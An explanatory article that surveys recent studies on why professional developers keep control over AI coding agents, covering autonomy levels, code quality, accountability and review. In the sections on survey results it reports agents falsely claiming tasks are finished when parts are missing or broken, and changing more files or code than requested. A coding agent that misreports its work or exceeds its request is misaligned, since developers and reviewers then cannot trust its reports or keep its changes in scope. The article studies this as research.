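# Why professional developers say they keep control over coding agents

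## What it means to hand a task to a coding agent, and who was asked about it

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language and reads, changes, runs and tests a software project's code over many steps. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines it as a large language model combined with a coding harness. The harness is ordinary software that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. Well-known examples of coding agents are Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot.

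The first AI coding tools only completed lines of code. GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021 as a stronger autocomplete, and Devin, billed as the first AI software engineer, followed in 2024, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). Ververs and colleagues say coding agents became mainstream with the launch of Claude Code in February 2025. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use, 37% in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025, but its question covered agents in any kind of work and its respondents included students and academics.

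Most of the professional developers whom researchers have questioned use coding agents but say they do not hand them whole tasks.

### From request to merged code

A developer might give a coding agent a small job, such as fixing an online shop's payment service, the program that sends each charge to a bank. When the bank doesn't respond, the service keeps trying without limit, so during an outage it floods the bank with requests. The developer asks the agent to make the service stop after three attempts.

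The agent searches the codebase, which is all of the product's source code, including parts that other people wrote years ago. It finds the loop that handles retries, opens the files around it, edits some lines and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still works as intended. If a test fails, the error message goes back into the model, which produces another edit. Huang and colleagues compare this cycle to a programmer's own round of editing, running and debugging.

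While working, the agent may stop to ask permission to run a command or open a file. Granting that permission is called action approval, and it is a separate check from reading the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that running a command can delete data and opening a file can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the finished code.

The finished change takes the form of a diff, a display of exactly which lines the change adds, removes or alters. For the retry limit it might look like this, with a minus sign before each line that goes and a plus sign before each line that comes in:

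```
- while not payment.succeeded:
-     payment.send()
+ for attempt in range(3):
+     payment.send()
+     if payment.succeeded:
+         break
```

The developer or the agent then submits the diff as a pull request, a proposal to change the codebase. Another person reviews the diff, asks questions, perhaps requests changes, and approves it. Someone then merges the pull request into the shared code, from which the team builds the version customers use.

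Even six lines of code involve decisions that the request left open. One is whether a missing reply counts as a failed payment. The bank may have taken the money and lost only the reply, in which case a second attempt charges the customer twice. Another is what happens to the order after the third failure. The code above stops without notifying anyone. If a person doesn't settle such points, the agent's code settles them by default, and much of the disagreement about control is over how often that matters.

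### Five degrees of handing over

Designers of automated systems traditionally gave each task either to the human or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes the alternative, a range of intermediate levels meant to keep the human operator involved. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues adapted one such scale for software work from a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris. Their version has five levels, ordered by who decides and who acts.

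| Level | Who decides and who acts | The retry limit at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | The developer does both | The developer finds the loop and rewrites it by hand |
| 2. Decision support | The developer does both, and the AI suggests | The AI flags the missing limit and proposes three attempts; the developer writes the code |
| 3. Consensual | The AI may do the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer signs off | The agent writes the change, tests it and opens a pull request, which waits for the developer's approval |
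| 4. Monitored | The AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto | The agent picks the limit, and its change merges that evening unless the developer stops it |
| 5. Full automation | The AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement | The agent detects the flood of requests, changes the code and releases it; the developer may read about it afterwards |

Choudhuri and colleagues single out two boundaries between levels. The action boundary is between levels 2 and 3, where the developer starts letting the AI do the work as well as make suggestions. The decision-making boundary is between levels 3 and 4, where the developer's approval becomes optional and the AI's decisions stand unless someone vetoes them. Handing over a whole task means crossing the decision-making boundary. Developers keep control at any level below it, so one who has not written code in months but approves every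 pull request still keeps control in this sense.

That makes level 3, where the median answer in their survey fell, a very wide category. One developer at level 3 writes a detailed plan for the retry limit, lets the agent carry out one step at a time and reads every line. Another types a single sentence, glances at the diff and clicks approve. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give a finer picture by following the work through time. They found four forms of oversight:

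- setting limits before the task starts, such as a list of things the agent must never delete
- planning the change together with the agent
- watching the agent while it runs
- reviewing the result afterwards

A developer can drop two or three of these and still be at level 3.

The numbers on this scale do not carry over to other surveys. Wu and colleagues first tested a five-level framework based on the user's role, but participants found it slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced it with a rating from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). A developer who answers 4 on that scale may well still approve every pull request. Ververs and colleagues used a different five-point scale, from "the human alone" to "the agent alone", with a midpoint meaning that both do about the same amount.

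### Who answered the researchers' questions

Five studies supply most of the evidence on why developers keep control, but their publication dates don't reliably show how old their data is. Three rely on answers from the summer and autumn of 2025. Ververs and colleagues say coding agents became much more reliable in November 2025, with the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Earlier complaints about sloppy code may therefore describe a problem that has since shrunk.

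Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers using agents and surveyed 99 developers, whom they found through their activity on AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They watched each of the 13 for 45 minutes, on tasks the developers chose, and interviewed them for another half hour. Everyone had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers deliberately left out beginners and, in the survey, most people who don't like AI. The title of their paper refers to "vibe coding", a style in which the user trusts the AI and forgets "that the code even exists". Theirs is the only one of the five studies in which researchers watched developers at work, though a single session shows little about how habits change.

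Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 frequent users of agents for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Few participants came from firms that have to watch their spending on AI, and the participants mostly gave agents small tasks rather than long ones.

The study by Choudhuri and colleagues is the largest. They emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers and got 1,193 responses. After they removed incomplete and careless responses, and people who had written nothing of substance, they had 448 developers and 1,535 answers about particular kinds of work. The sample excludes developers at other companies and those with no experience of AI tools. Respondents wrote in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle and why. Three language models then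 placed each answer on the five-level scale by majority vote, and two researchers who recoded a sample by hand agreed closely with the result. The study therefore records what developers want, which may differ from what they do. The refusals it found are probably a conservative estimate, as the researchers argue, because Microsoft is enthusiastic about AI.

The paper came out in July 2026, but the answers are a year older. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) reports a Microsoft survey from July 2025 with the same 8,000 invitations, 1,193 responses and exclusions, which left 860 people. Removing the 412 whose written answers had no substance leaves exactly 448. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) also draws on that survey, so a reader of all three papers could easily count the same developers three times.

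The other two studies are more recent. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people in August and September 2026. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All of them were using coding agents at the time, so the sample leaves out developers who had given agents up or never tried them. The sample is also less uniformly professional than the others, with 43% answering as developers or interns in industry and about a third as freelance or independent developers. The survey does record reported practice, since its questions concerned the past month.

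Ververs and colleagues analysed what four prominent engineers (Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison) wrote in 2025 about their own work with agents. They then surveyed 242 people between 4 August and 15 September 2026, asking who should do each of 19 kinds of work. They recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so developers in most of the world are barely represented. But 69 of the 242 were not users of coding agents by the researchers' definition, which makes this the only one of the five studies where users can be compared with non-users.

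None of these samples represents the whole profession. They lean towards experienced men in North America and Europe who already use AI, so their percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

### The reasons developers give

Developers repeatedly give four reasons for keeping control over coding agents. The first is that the code has to be correct, and later developers have to be able to understand and change it. The second is that someone has to be accountable for what ships. Ververs and colleagues borrow a distinction from project management between doing a task and being accountable for it, and in their reading of the four engineers, an agent can do a task but never be accountable for it. The third is that someone has to know the codebase well enough to fix it when it breaks. The fourth is that many developers enjoy programming and see it as part of who they are.

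A fifth, less discussed reason is that supervising an agent can take more effort than doing the work. Wu and colleagues asked developers when they chose to work without an agent, and let them pick several answers. The most common, from 59%, was when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. 51% did so when they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% when further guidance and correction would take more effort than the task itself. Because the question was about leaving the agent out altogether, which is level 1 on the scale above, the answers are weaker evidence of why someone who has let an agent write the code still insists on approving it.

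The retry limit shows how the work of delegating adds up. A developer who knows the payment service can add it in a couple of minutes. Delegating it means explaining what counts as a failure, waiting, reading the diff and checking that nothing else has changed. If something is wrong, the developer has to explain again. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard that each correction also meant reviewing the whole change again, because the agent might have altered other places. One respondent to Wu and colleagues complained of "spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

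Huang and colleagues offer four explanations for why professionals avoid vibe coding, and enjoyment of programming is not among them. Two of the four concern the time and effort of dealing with an agent's mistakes. Agents that lack the developer's knowledge of a familiar codebase cause frustrating rounds of correction, and failures in an unfamiliar field take a long time to resolve.

This is a reason for keeping particular tasks, not a verdict on agents in general. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, with understanding and reviewing code they had not written at the top. Better agents should need fewer corrections, but they do less to shorten the explanation, and they don't shorten the check at all as long as the developer insists on making it. The fifth reason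 could therefore still hold for small changes in familiar code even after agents improve a good deal, but it looks much weaker for a job that would take a person a week.

### A question for sorting the reasons

To tell the reasons apart, it helps to ask whether each would still hold if the agent's work were as good as a trusted colleague's. Developers accept code from colleagues all the time, so the comparison is familiar to them. Holding the quality of the work fixed also shows which reasons don't depend on it.

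Suppose three developers all refuse to let the agent merge the retry limit without their approval. The first has seen agents overlook the danger of charging a customer twice, an objection that would no longer apply if the agent were as careful as a good colleague. The second has to sign the approval and gets the call at night if payments fail. That reason holds however good the code is, unless the rule about who signs and who gets called changes. The third likes this sort of puzzle and would also turn down a colleague's offer to do it.

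The second developer's reason comes from how a team assigns responsibility, not from the limits of agents or from professional identity. The need for someone to know the codebase often has the same source. A colleague who wrote the code can be held accountable for it, remembers last year's outage and will be around next month to explain what the code does. An agent could write identical code and offer none of that. Wanting to practise a skill is harder to classify. One respondent to Ververs and colleagues wanted to keep doing some work alone to stay able to judge what an agent produces. That is a reason about training, though it might also be a convenient one for a person who enjoys the work.

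That last possibility is a general problem, because the reason someone states need not be what causes the behaviour. Concern for quality sounds more professional than fear for one's job or simply liking to type code. Ververs and colleagues tried to limit such respectable answers by asking about accountability after asking who should do what, so that the topic would not push people towards claiming more for the human. Only 14 of 154 written answers stated a preference without an engineering argument. Preference may matter little, or developers may reach for engineering arguments by habit when asked why they work as they do.

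Developers may not mention some causes of their behaviour when asked for reasons. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of a task, and note that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project at once. A developer who leaves such a setting alone has made no judgement about payments or any other kind of task. Choudhuri and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having respondents rate each kind of task, for instance on how accountable they felt for it and how far they identified with it, and then checking which ratings were associated with less autonomy for the AI. This method does not require people to know their own motives, but a survey taken at one moment can only show that two things occur together.

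No study asked developers the sorting question directly, so the answer for each reason must come from indirect evidence. A few respondents come close to answering it unprompted. One Microsoft developer would be happy for AI to take over code review "if it's capable", and testing too, but said both would still need mandatory human review afterwards.

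## The first reason: the code must be correct and easy to change later

Developers who keep control for the sake of quality want code that is correct, even in rare cases that nobody tried out, and maintainable, meaning easy for others to understand and change. An agent's change may work on the day it is merged, but the company could run that code for ten years, and other people will have to fix it and build on it. One developer whom Huang and colleagues observed feared that agents would let people who lack the skill produce software that seems to work but is "kind of a nightmare to maintain".

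In the survey half of that study, 67 of 99 respondents named quality attributes, such as correctness and readability, among their priorities when using agents. The figure may be a little high because the questionnaire first asked for three important things in software development generally, and only then which of them mattered most with agents, so respondents were already thinking about their principles. But four of the 13 observed developers raised such attributes without being asked, and two had written their preferences for readable code or early testing into their agents' standing instructions.

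Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 software engineers with long experience of coding agents. The most common worry, raised by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review. Review is the last human check, which helps explain why many developers also want to be involved in the design, before there is any code to review. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 50 of the 99 respondents said they decided the architecture and requirements themselves.

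### Which tasks developers trust agents with

Huang and colleagues went through the survey answers for every mention of a task and counted how many respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for it. These are some of the results:

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small, simple or straightforward tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
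| High-level plans, such as the architecture of a project | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Working with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic and tasks that need domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

Legacy code is old code that a team has inherited and still depends on. Business logic means the rules of a particular business, such as which orders qualify for a refund.

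Nobody rated every task, so 3 against 17 for legacy code means that 20 people brought it up and 79 didn't. Some answers came from questions about which tasks people preferred to do with or without an agent, so a count may mix what agents do badly with what developers would rather do themselves. Still, most of the ratios are so lopsided that a few misread answers would not reverse them.

The tasks that developers distrust agents with mostly depend on knowledge that is hard to find in the request or in public examples. Size alone doesn't explain the distrust. Respondents considered agents unsuitable for big tasks by seven to one, but one observed developer had used agents to move a product to React, a popular library for building web pages, in three days instead of an estimated two weeks. The developer didn't think anyone had found a bug since. Huang and colleagues suspect that this worked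 because React is so common and earlier code had laid the groundwork.

How long the code has to last also matters. All 12 respondents who mentioned prototypes or small projects considered agents suitable for them. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a demo whose design didn't matter. Someone who kept control purely out of love for programming would have little reason to make that exception. Concern about maintenance could explain it, but so could concern about blame, since developers don't get called at night to fix a demo.

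Besides the effort of fixing an agent's mistakes, Huang and colleagues give two explanations for why professionals don't let agents run freely. Professionals value software engineering principles that are hard to instil fully in an agent, and they work on production software that real people depend on. The quality argument depends on both explanations. Mistakes do more harm when people depend on the software, but that is a reason for control only if developers expect agents to make too many mistakes.

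### How working code goes wrong

Developers describe several ways in which an agent can do what the request says and still leave the codebase worse.

The most basic problem is that the request leaves things out. An interviewee in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study explained this with a journey. Asked to go from X to Y with a stop at T, an agent writes code for exactly that journey, while an experienced programmer would expect the stop to vary and make its length a setting. The retry limit in the payment service has the same weakness, because the request was for three attempts and the diff hard-codes the number 3. If the shop later adds a bank that needs five, someone has to find that number and work out whether anything else depends on it.

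People who know a project fill such gaps without noticing. They also consider security, speed and maintainability when nobody has mentioned them. Developers therefore find it hard to close the gaps in advance, because they have to work out which parts of their own knowledge the agent lacks. One interviewee kept telling agents to write in Python even where that seemed obvious. Another said that developers "don't always know in advance" how much guidance an agent will need. A detailed plan supplies much of the missing knowledge, which is probably why the agents in the table do so well at following plans and so badly at business logic.

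Agents also write functions that the codebase already has. A respondent to Huang and colleagues complained of custom code "for pre-existing functions in core libraries". An agent may read only part of a large codebase, so it can miss an existing function that has an unexpected name or sits in a file it never opens. But Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* that agents sometimes rewrote functions even after opening the files that contained them, so better searching would not fully solve the problem.

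On a long job, an agent may start making design decisions that don't fit together. Most programming problems have many acceptable solutions, and a project works best if it uses the same one throughout. Someone Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later, until the result was "a hodgepodge of a project". For example, an agent might store prices in whole cents in the shopping basket and in euros in the invoices. Each part would pass its own tests, but an invoice that took a price from the basket without converting it would be a hundred times too high.

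Developers respond by giving agents less to do at once. The developers Huang and colleagues observed asked for a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. These developers kept control by returning to the plan every few minutes as well as approving the code at the end.

Developers also complain that agents change more than the request called for. Eight of the 13 observed developers mentioned extra files, rewritten sections or packages that nobody needed. Developers have to review each extra line, and it may break something that another part of the product relies on. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an example from astropy, an open-source library for astronomers. A single agent, asked to add one option to the code that writes tables, did it in 24 lines and passed the tests. The researchers then tried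 a set-up in which a second agent reviewed the plan and a third criticised the review. The reviewing agent asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, which had nothing to do with the task. The main agent then added a reading function and removed an existing setting, and the larger patch failed the tests.

Over-engineering, which means building something more complex than the job needs, often starts with a reasonable-sounding question, as that patch did. An example is a system that can handle any payment provider, built for a shop that uses only one. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two AI models to label why agents' successful patches were longer than the human ones. The models labeled wordy code and changes outside the task as causes in roughly half or more of these patches each, and general over-engineering in only about a tenth.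 Some extra length is useful. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found that most of the additional edits in one set of tasks were tests and documentation, which a reviewer may want.

### How common the complaints are

The survey by Wu and colleagues shows how widely users of agents share these complaints. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, respondents most often chose these three reasons:

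- the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%)
- it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%)
- it had changed more than they requested (51%)

Fewer stepped in because the agent was about to change files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%). So more developers reported stepping in over what the agent was building than over immediate danger. These are percentages of developers, so they don't show how often each one stepped in.

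In response to a separate question about frequency, 41% of respondents said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, 41% often saw over-engineered solutions, and 39% often got output that looked plausible but was wrong. False claims of completion are a particular problem for anyone thinking of handing over a whole task, because the agent's report is then the main sign that the work is done. A developer who can't rely on that report has to look at the code or try out the result.

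Over time, 65% of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. This is the most direct support for the maintainability complaint in any of these surveys. It is also the hardest result to interpret, because codebases tend to grow more complex with age even when only people work on them, and respondents had no copy of their project built without agents to compare. The answers date from August and September 2026, so developers still had this complaint after agents improved at the end of 2025.

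### A patch that passes its tests and makes the next change dearer

Duplicated code is easiest to understand from an example. Suppose the online shop also pays refunds, and two years ago someone wrote a function for sending requests to the bank:

```
def send_to_bank(request):
    for attempt in range(3):
        reply = bank.send(request)
        if reply:
            return reply
    raise BankUnavailable
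```

The function tries three times. If the bank never replies, it raises an error named `BankUnavailable`, and other code in the shop responds to that error by asking the customer to try again later. To limit the retries for payments, a developer who knew about this function would simply call it. But it sits among the files for refunds, and the agent, working on payments, writes its own:

```
def send_payment(payment):
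    for attempt in range(3):
        reply = bank.send(payment)
        if reply:
            return reply
    return "declined"
```

The tests check that a payment goes through when the bank replies, that the shop never sends more than three requests, and that an order without a reply doesn't count as paid. Both solutions pass. The reviewer is unlikely to notice anything either, because a diff shows only changed lines, and the older function isn't among them.

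A few months later, the bank offers a way to prevent double charges. If the shop puts a reference number on each request, the bank will ignore any repeat with the same number. If the agent had used the existing function, a developer could add the number for both refunds and payments in one place. Instead, the developer has to discover the second function, change it too and test both. If they miss it, the shop can still charge customers twice, and no test will fail because nobody has written one for reference numbers on payments.

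The last line of the agent's function causes a different problem. The team sets up an alarm for bank outages, triggered by the `BankUnavailable` error. During the next outage, the payment code records each payment as declined instead of raising that error, so the staff see many rejected cards and start looking for the fault in the wrong place.

Duplicate code does more harm as copies build up. One duplicate might waste half an hour, which is a weak argument against agents. But suppose there are five copies of the bank code, and a developer who changes one has a 90% chance of finding each of the other four. The chance of finding all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so roughly one change in three leaves an outdated copy behind. People write duplicates too, but Ma and colleagues are more worried about agents because they produce code much faster than people can check it.

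Researchers have seen both of these problems in experiments. Ma and colleagues found that duplicated logic built up over a series of requests while the share of tests passed barely changed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where human and agent code passed the same tests but an agent's next change worked only on the human version. Altered error handling like that in the example was one of the warning signs. However, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports no measurable disadvantage for later agents when the code they inherited passed all earlier tests.

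### What should happen as agents improve

If developers hold back because of code quality, they should give agents more freedom as the code gets better. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy. In 115 of 175 usable answers (66%), developers asked for more reliable work. In 104 (59%), they asked for limits on what the agent may do, a clearer view of what it is doing, or an easy way to undo its work. These requests also fit the quality argument, since a mistake that is easy to spot and reverse does less damage.

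Developers will probably give up control over well-specified tasks first and business logic last. Better agents should duplicate fewer functions and make fewer inconsistent decisions, but missing knowledge is harder to fix. If the plan to add a second bank exists only in a conversation between two managers, an agent can't discover it through programming skill, and a newly hired human would have the same difficulty. The agent could ask, or the team could write more down.

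Some complaints already seem to be losing force. In 2025, one of Huang and colleagues' respondents said that new models were "surprisingly good at developing even larger tasks", whereas a few months earlier the work had to be cut into small pieces. Goel and colleagues tested 18 more recent models and found that, by their main measure, the share of code that was necessary was about the same for agents as for developers. But in the late summer of 2026, half of Wu and colleagues' respondents were still stepping in because of unrequested changes. Huang and colleagues accept that better agents may suit more kinds of task and need less line-by-line review, but they expect production software to still need human supervision. Their data from 2025 can't show whether that is right.

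Many teams review their own members' code, so even an agent as good as a trusted colleague would not automatically get to merge its own work. Concern for quality would then justify an ordinary review, but not directing the agent's every step and reading every line more suspiciously than a colleague's. To drop the approval step, a team would need agents that make fewer mistakes than its members, or mistakes that are easy to undo. If developers still supervise agents just as closely once serious mistakes have become rare, concern for quality can't be their main reason.

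## The second reason: the developer answers for what ships

A developer who thinks an agent's code is excellent may still refuse to merge it without reading it. If an agent's change to a retry limit causes customers to be charged twice, managers will want a person to explain it. Managers can't discipline the agent and customers can't sue it, so the developer whose name is on the change will have to answer for it, and therefore wants to control what it contains.

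Almost every developer surveyed accepts the premise of this argument, that a person must answer for the code because an agent can't. The argument's conclusion is that this person has to control the agent closely, perhaps by reading every line. But developers who accept the premise differ greatly in how closely they control their agents.

### Doing the work and answering for it

Ververs and colleagues take their distinction between the two from a responsibility matrix, a project-management chart that records each person's role in each task. The first of its four roles, "responsible," has a misleading name because it only means doing the work.

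| Role | Meaning | In the retry-limit example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Does the work | The agent, which edits the loop and runs the tests |
| Accountable | Answers for the result | The developer who asked for the change and approved it |
| Consulted | Gives advice | The agent, if the developer asks it how the payment code works |
| Informed | Needs to know what matters for the task | The agent, which has to know that a lost reply may hide a successful payment |

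The researchers' survey asked whether a developer who used an agent should be "just as accountable" for defective code as if they had written it themselves. Among users of coding agents, 90% agreed and 2% disagreed. Among non-users, 94% agreed. Most people in both groups also accepted that tool error, human error or both can cause a defect. So they hold the developer accountable even for defects that aren't the developer's fault.

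Agreement this broad is rare in research on coding agents, but endorsing a principle in an anonymous survey has no consequences for the respondent. The question also listed no one else who might be responsible, such as the employer, the reviewer or the company that made the agent.

Some developers explicitly give accountability as their reason for keeping close control. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents reviewed agents' output independently because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". A Microsoft developer in the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues didn't want AI to handle any of a task, "given that I am accountable for it", but welcomed its feedback on design and code. Another said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Across that survey, developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work.

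### Whom reviewers hold responsible

Colleagues also want a person to be accountable for the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries and asked them the same questions about pull requests by humans and by AI. Of these, 14.6% would pause the review of a human's change if ownership was unclear, meaning that nobody had plainly taken charge of the code, and 29.3% would do so for an AI-written change. If they had doubts they couldn't resolve, 19.4% would block a human's change and 43.9% would block an AI's. The difference in blocking is harder to interpret, because reviewers may simply expect worse code from an AI. The ownership question comes closer to isolating concern about having no person to answer for the code.

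*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, describes what reviewers want to see before they spend time on an AI-written change. Evidence that a known person would maintain the code mattered to 41.8%, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Passing tests (66.5%) and a clear description (56.9%) were more common conditions, so accountability is one requirement among several. But it can change how reviewers treat the others. "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output", one reviewer wrote. Of those who explained how their communication changed, about a quarter said AI-written changes made little difference, or were even efficient to discuss, when a trusted person took responsibility for them.

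An interview study by Alami and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found that peer review can turn one person's responsibility into a collective one, and that replacing the reviewer with a language model disrupts this. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) describes accountability among colleagues as working "like a social contract". When a language model did the reviewing, engineers still felt accountable to their own standards, but no longer to their peers. Both studies concern AI as a reviewer. When an agent writes the code, there is no human author to share accountability, so the people who remain have to answer for more.

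Fear of legal trouble is another reason. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2026), Dorner, Bauer and colleagues asked 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson, how they expected code review to change over five years. Several thought people would still have to review AI-generated code for legal and organisational reasons, and one mentioned avoiding lawsuits. The researchers chose not to count how often each theme came up, so the answers can't show how common this worry is.

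### What contracts and project rules settle

Companies that sell AI coding tools decline in writing to answer for the code. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine tools, as published online in February 2026. The policies usually give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for checking that it is correct and legal. OpenAI's users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". GitHub makes Copilot users responsible for ensuring that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Anthropic's consumer terms put the risk on the user and cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Cursor and Replit also require users to cover certain losses or legal claims that arise from their use of the product.

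Such terms only divide responsibility between the provider and its customer. When an employer buys the subscription, it is normally the customer, and company rules determine what happens to the developer who approved the change. The terms are therefore good evidence that the agent's maker won't take the blame, but weaker evidence that a particular developer will. They also leave the method of checking fairly open. OpenAI's clause mentions human review "as appropriate", which doesn't require anyone to read every line.

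Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared providers' terms with the documentation of four coding agents and of the platform controls around them. They found no documented feature that would record whether a user had done the checking the terms require. An approval on a pull request shows that someone with the authority to approve it did so, but not what that person understood. This was true before agents existed.

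Their most striking case is Cursor, whose terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion. Its documentation, however, describes how Cursor can evaluate a change itself and record an approval if the risk is below a threshold that a person set earlier. A developer could then have to answer for a change that no human had looked at. Of the other three agents, two require some action by a person before a merge, and the documentation of the third only advises it.

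Farrag and Saber connect such cases with the "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. When an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little real control. This strengthens the developers' argument, because someone who expects to be blamed anyway has good reason to insist on enough control to make that blame fair. But a company could also remove the unfairness by changing who takes the blame. If an agent approves low-risk changes on its own, it makes more sense to question the person who chose the threshold than the developer who typed the request.

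Open-source projects have had to write their own rules, because anyone can send them code. Hora and Robbes, whose count Rahman and colleagues cite, looked at 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found that 118 had policies on AI. Of these policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects reject AI-generated code, partly because they doubt that anyone will answer for it. Others accept it but make the human contributor responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining the result, so a promise to take the consequences isn't enough.

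### From answering for code to reading it

The four engineers whom Ververs and colleagues studied all leave accountability with the human, but they have different ideas of what it requires:

- **Armin Ronacher** holds that ownership doesn't pass to the AI, whoever wrote the code. "I still review every line", he writes, and he judges each one as if it were his own.
- **Simon Willison** holds that a developer's job is to deliver code proven to work. He wants to see the change working for himself, and he wants an automated test that fails if someone takes the change out again. Handing colleagues large untested changes is, to him, "a dereliction of duty".
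- **Mitchell Hashimoto** insists on a thorough manual review before AI-written code ships. He tolerated ugly simulation code from an agent because it wasn't part of the released program.
- **Peter Steinberger** reads little of the code, but keeps track of how the system fits together and looks at key parts.

To check the retry limit, Ronacher would read all six lines. Willison would probably cut the connection to a test version of the bank and check that the requests stop after the third. Hashimoto might let the agent try several versions and read only the one he planned to release. Steinberger might be satisfied once he knew which part of the system handled retries.

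Steinberger is the weakest example of the shared premise. The researchers inferred his sense of ownership from his attention to architecture, whereas the other three write about their duties directly. The four also work in different circumstances. The researchers describe Ronacher's material as about production infrastructure and Steinberger's as about working alone with many agents in parallel. Some of the difference in how much control they keep may come from who else depends on the code.

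The survey shows a similar split between deciding and reviewing. Among agent users, 86% said the final judgment that a change is ready to ship belongs wholly or mainly to the human, but only 36% said the same about reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems. So at least half of the users keep the decision mainly with a person while giving the agent an equal or larger share of the review. They evidently don't think that answering for code requires them to do all the checking themselves.

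Managers have always answered for code they haven't read. The online shop's head of engineering answers to the board when payments fail, and has probably read none of the payment code. The lead maintainer of a large open-source project may merge a change because the person who looks after that part of the code recommends it. Nobody considers this careless as long as the manager or maintainer has good grounds for relying on others. They know the programmers and their past work, have tests, and can expect the programmers to answer for their own mistakes.

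Tests work the same way whoever wrote the code, but reviewers trust them less when an AI wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 28.5% of reviewers counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence to approve a human's change, compared with 55.2% for an AI's change.

A reviewer's knowledge of the author is harder to replace. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that reviewers can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, while a language model's competence is uneven and partly random. This is a limit of current agents, and measurement could reduce it. A team that merges thousands of agent changes can count how many failed, which is more than most managers know about their staff. The count becomes less useful when the provider replaces the model.

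Supervising an agent differs from managing people because an agent isn't personally accountable for the code it writes. A colleague who breaks the payment service has a reputation to repair, and a manager can take that person off payments work. If an agent breaks it, the team can stop using the agent and the provider may lose a customer, but the agent had no reason to fear either outcome when it wrote the code. On this view, a developer supervising an agent is in a worse position than a manager supervising people, and should check more.

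One purpose of the threat of consequences is to make people careful. Developers answer for programs whose machine instructions they have never read, because they trust the compiler, the tool that translates source code into those instructions. Like an agent, a compiler has no reputation to lose, but it has earned that trust by very rarely being wrong. An agent has a harder job, since it must interpret requests that leave things out, but if its record became comparably good, it would hardly matter that it has nothing to lose.

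When a colleague's change fails, the author explains it, and the person who approved it is only "partially responsible", in the words of the Microsoft developer who worried about putting a name to an approval. When an agent's change fails, the developer who requested it has no author to share the blame with. Better agents would fail less often, but the developer would still take the blame alone when they did.

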